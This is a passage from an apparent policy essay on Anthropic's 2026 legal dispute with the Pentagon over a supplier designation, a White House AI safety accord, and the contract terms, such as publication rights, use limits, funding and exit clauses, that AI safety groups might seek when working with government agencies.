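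The government's lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to check the way it checks hardware. Safety advocates make a similar argument about misalignment. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. If opacity is the danger, any replacement for Claude would pose it too, and a company's agreement to all lawful uses doesn't make its model easier to inspect.

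The litigation will probably last for years. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected on November 20 that the full D.C. court would rehear the case, because it had reversed several earlier rulings that favored the government. Anthropic argues that the September decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Congress could settle part of the question sooner. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that the pending defense bill would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company just for declining contract terms.

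### What did refusing cost?

Anthropic kept its two limits, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from finding another supplier. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had signed Pentagon contracts in 2025 about as large as Anthropic's. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken his customer, so his word alone isn't enough to judge the deal. But one company's refusal can't keep AI out of autonomous weapons if its rivals will supply it.

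The dispute also spread to agencies that had no quarrel with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury and the State Department were cutting ties. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had built the nuclear classifier with Anthropic, sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether the orders interrupted any safety testing. A partnership with a civilian-minded agency therefore depends on the president's goodwill, at least until a court intervenes.

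Anthropic told the court that if the ban returned, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

The company had some protection that most safety groups lack, because it had other customers, money for lawyers and, from April, a model that the government badly wanted. White House officials discussed working together on Mythos while government lawyers were defending the ban. In early September the commerce secretary suggested that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", while Michael insisted that the designation stood, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*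 (2026).

Anthropic's years of security work also brought it allies. Retired senior officers and former national security officials filed briefs supporting the company, as did Saif Khan, who had worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. A small research group with one government contract would have much less support.

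### A softer bargain at the White House

On September 29, 2026, four days after the D.C. ruling, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in signing a White House accord on AI safety. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President Vance presented working with companies as an alternative to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

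The accord had no dates until early December, when the task force met the companies and agreed on December and January deadlines for safety teams, auditors and internal standards. Stan reports that Michael, who had written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, attended that meeting as a vice chair of the task force.

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up limits on what a customer could do with Claude, whereas the White House, under its accord, wants companies to check their own models, which they mostly said they were already doing. That promise is easy to sign, but the accord may still help because an outside auditor could find faults that a company's own staff missed or preferred to ignore.

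Each company hires its own auditor, and auditors who depend on a client for their fees may be reluctant to report that its model is dangerous. The announced commitments also set no penalty for missing a deadline and don't require anyone to publish the results. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. If it does, the current wording will matter a lot, so safety advocates should ask now that audits cover misalignment and that auditors publish at least a summary.

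### Terms worth seeking

A written scope is the easiest term to get. It should name the task, the data each side will provide, who can see the results, and which new uses need a new agreement. It should also cover exceptions. Much of the argument over Anthropic's supposed "approval role" came from what its leaders had said in one meeting about exceptions to the limits. A written rule for likely emergencies, agreed in advance, would have left less to argue about. But a written scope also makes the partnership less flexible. An official with an urgent problem may call a contractor who asks fewer questions, and the safety group will then hear about fewer urgent problems.

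Insisting on publication rights has a larger downside, because those rights determine which secrets an agency will share. A reasonable clause would give the agency 60 days to remove classified or dangerous details, after which the researchers could publish the rest and say that they had left something out. A 1985 presidential directive provides a precedent for openness. It requires the government to keep the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify them if they have to stay secret. Pentagon contracts for other kinds of research often require approval before release, so the researchers' freedom to publish can depend on whether the contract describes their work as fundamental.

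A group that insists on publishing everything will never see weapons designs or intelligence on foreign labs. It could have a few staff with security clearances check dangerous details while the rest do research that anyone can read. The cleared staff would know things they couldn't tell their colleagues, which can strain a small organization.

Limits on use are the hardest terms to get from the Pentagon and the hardest to enforce. Anthropic's were only contractual. It couldn't see how the military used Claude, so it would have learned of a violation only if somebody told it, and it couldn't switch off a model already on military systems. Someone with the right clearances, such as the agency's inspector general, therefore needs to check that the agency follows the limit. The Pentagon may refuse such a limit and end the partnership, and after the D.C. ruling it may also label a company that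 insists on one. A research group could avoid much of this by working with agencies that don't need the use it wants to forbid.

Some limits should also be set by law. If Congress required human approval for certain weapons, or banned some kinds of AI surveillance, the rule would bind every supplier and resolve the Pentagon's objection that a private company was making the decision. Until then, a company's own limits are better than none, but they mostly affect which company's model the military uses.

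Outside funding makes the other terms credible because it lets a group threaten to leave. A group can't credibly make that threat if the agency pays for 16 of its 20 staff, but if the agency pays for only four, losing the contract would be painful but survivable. Limiting agency funding means giving up some money and some access, since a company usually needs a sponsor with classified work before it can get a facility clearance. Private money can also limit a group's independence, because a group that depends on one donor, or on the AI companies it studies, has to avoid offending them instead of the agency.

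The Pentagon might welcome a contract that sets out how an AI company can leave. One of Michael's stated fears was that Anthropic would cut off or alter Claude during a military operation. The contract could require six months' notice, forbid changes to a deployed model during that time, and specify who returns or deletes what. Commanders could then plan for the departure, and the company could leave without a public fight. But the company would have to keep supporting the military for months after deciding it objected to the work.

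Individuals can't leave as completely, because a researcher who receives classified information has to keep it secret for life, even after quitting in protest. Before accepting a clearance, researchers should therefore publish what they already know and keep dated copies, so that nobody can later claim they learned it from the government.
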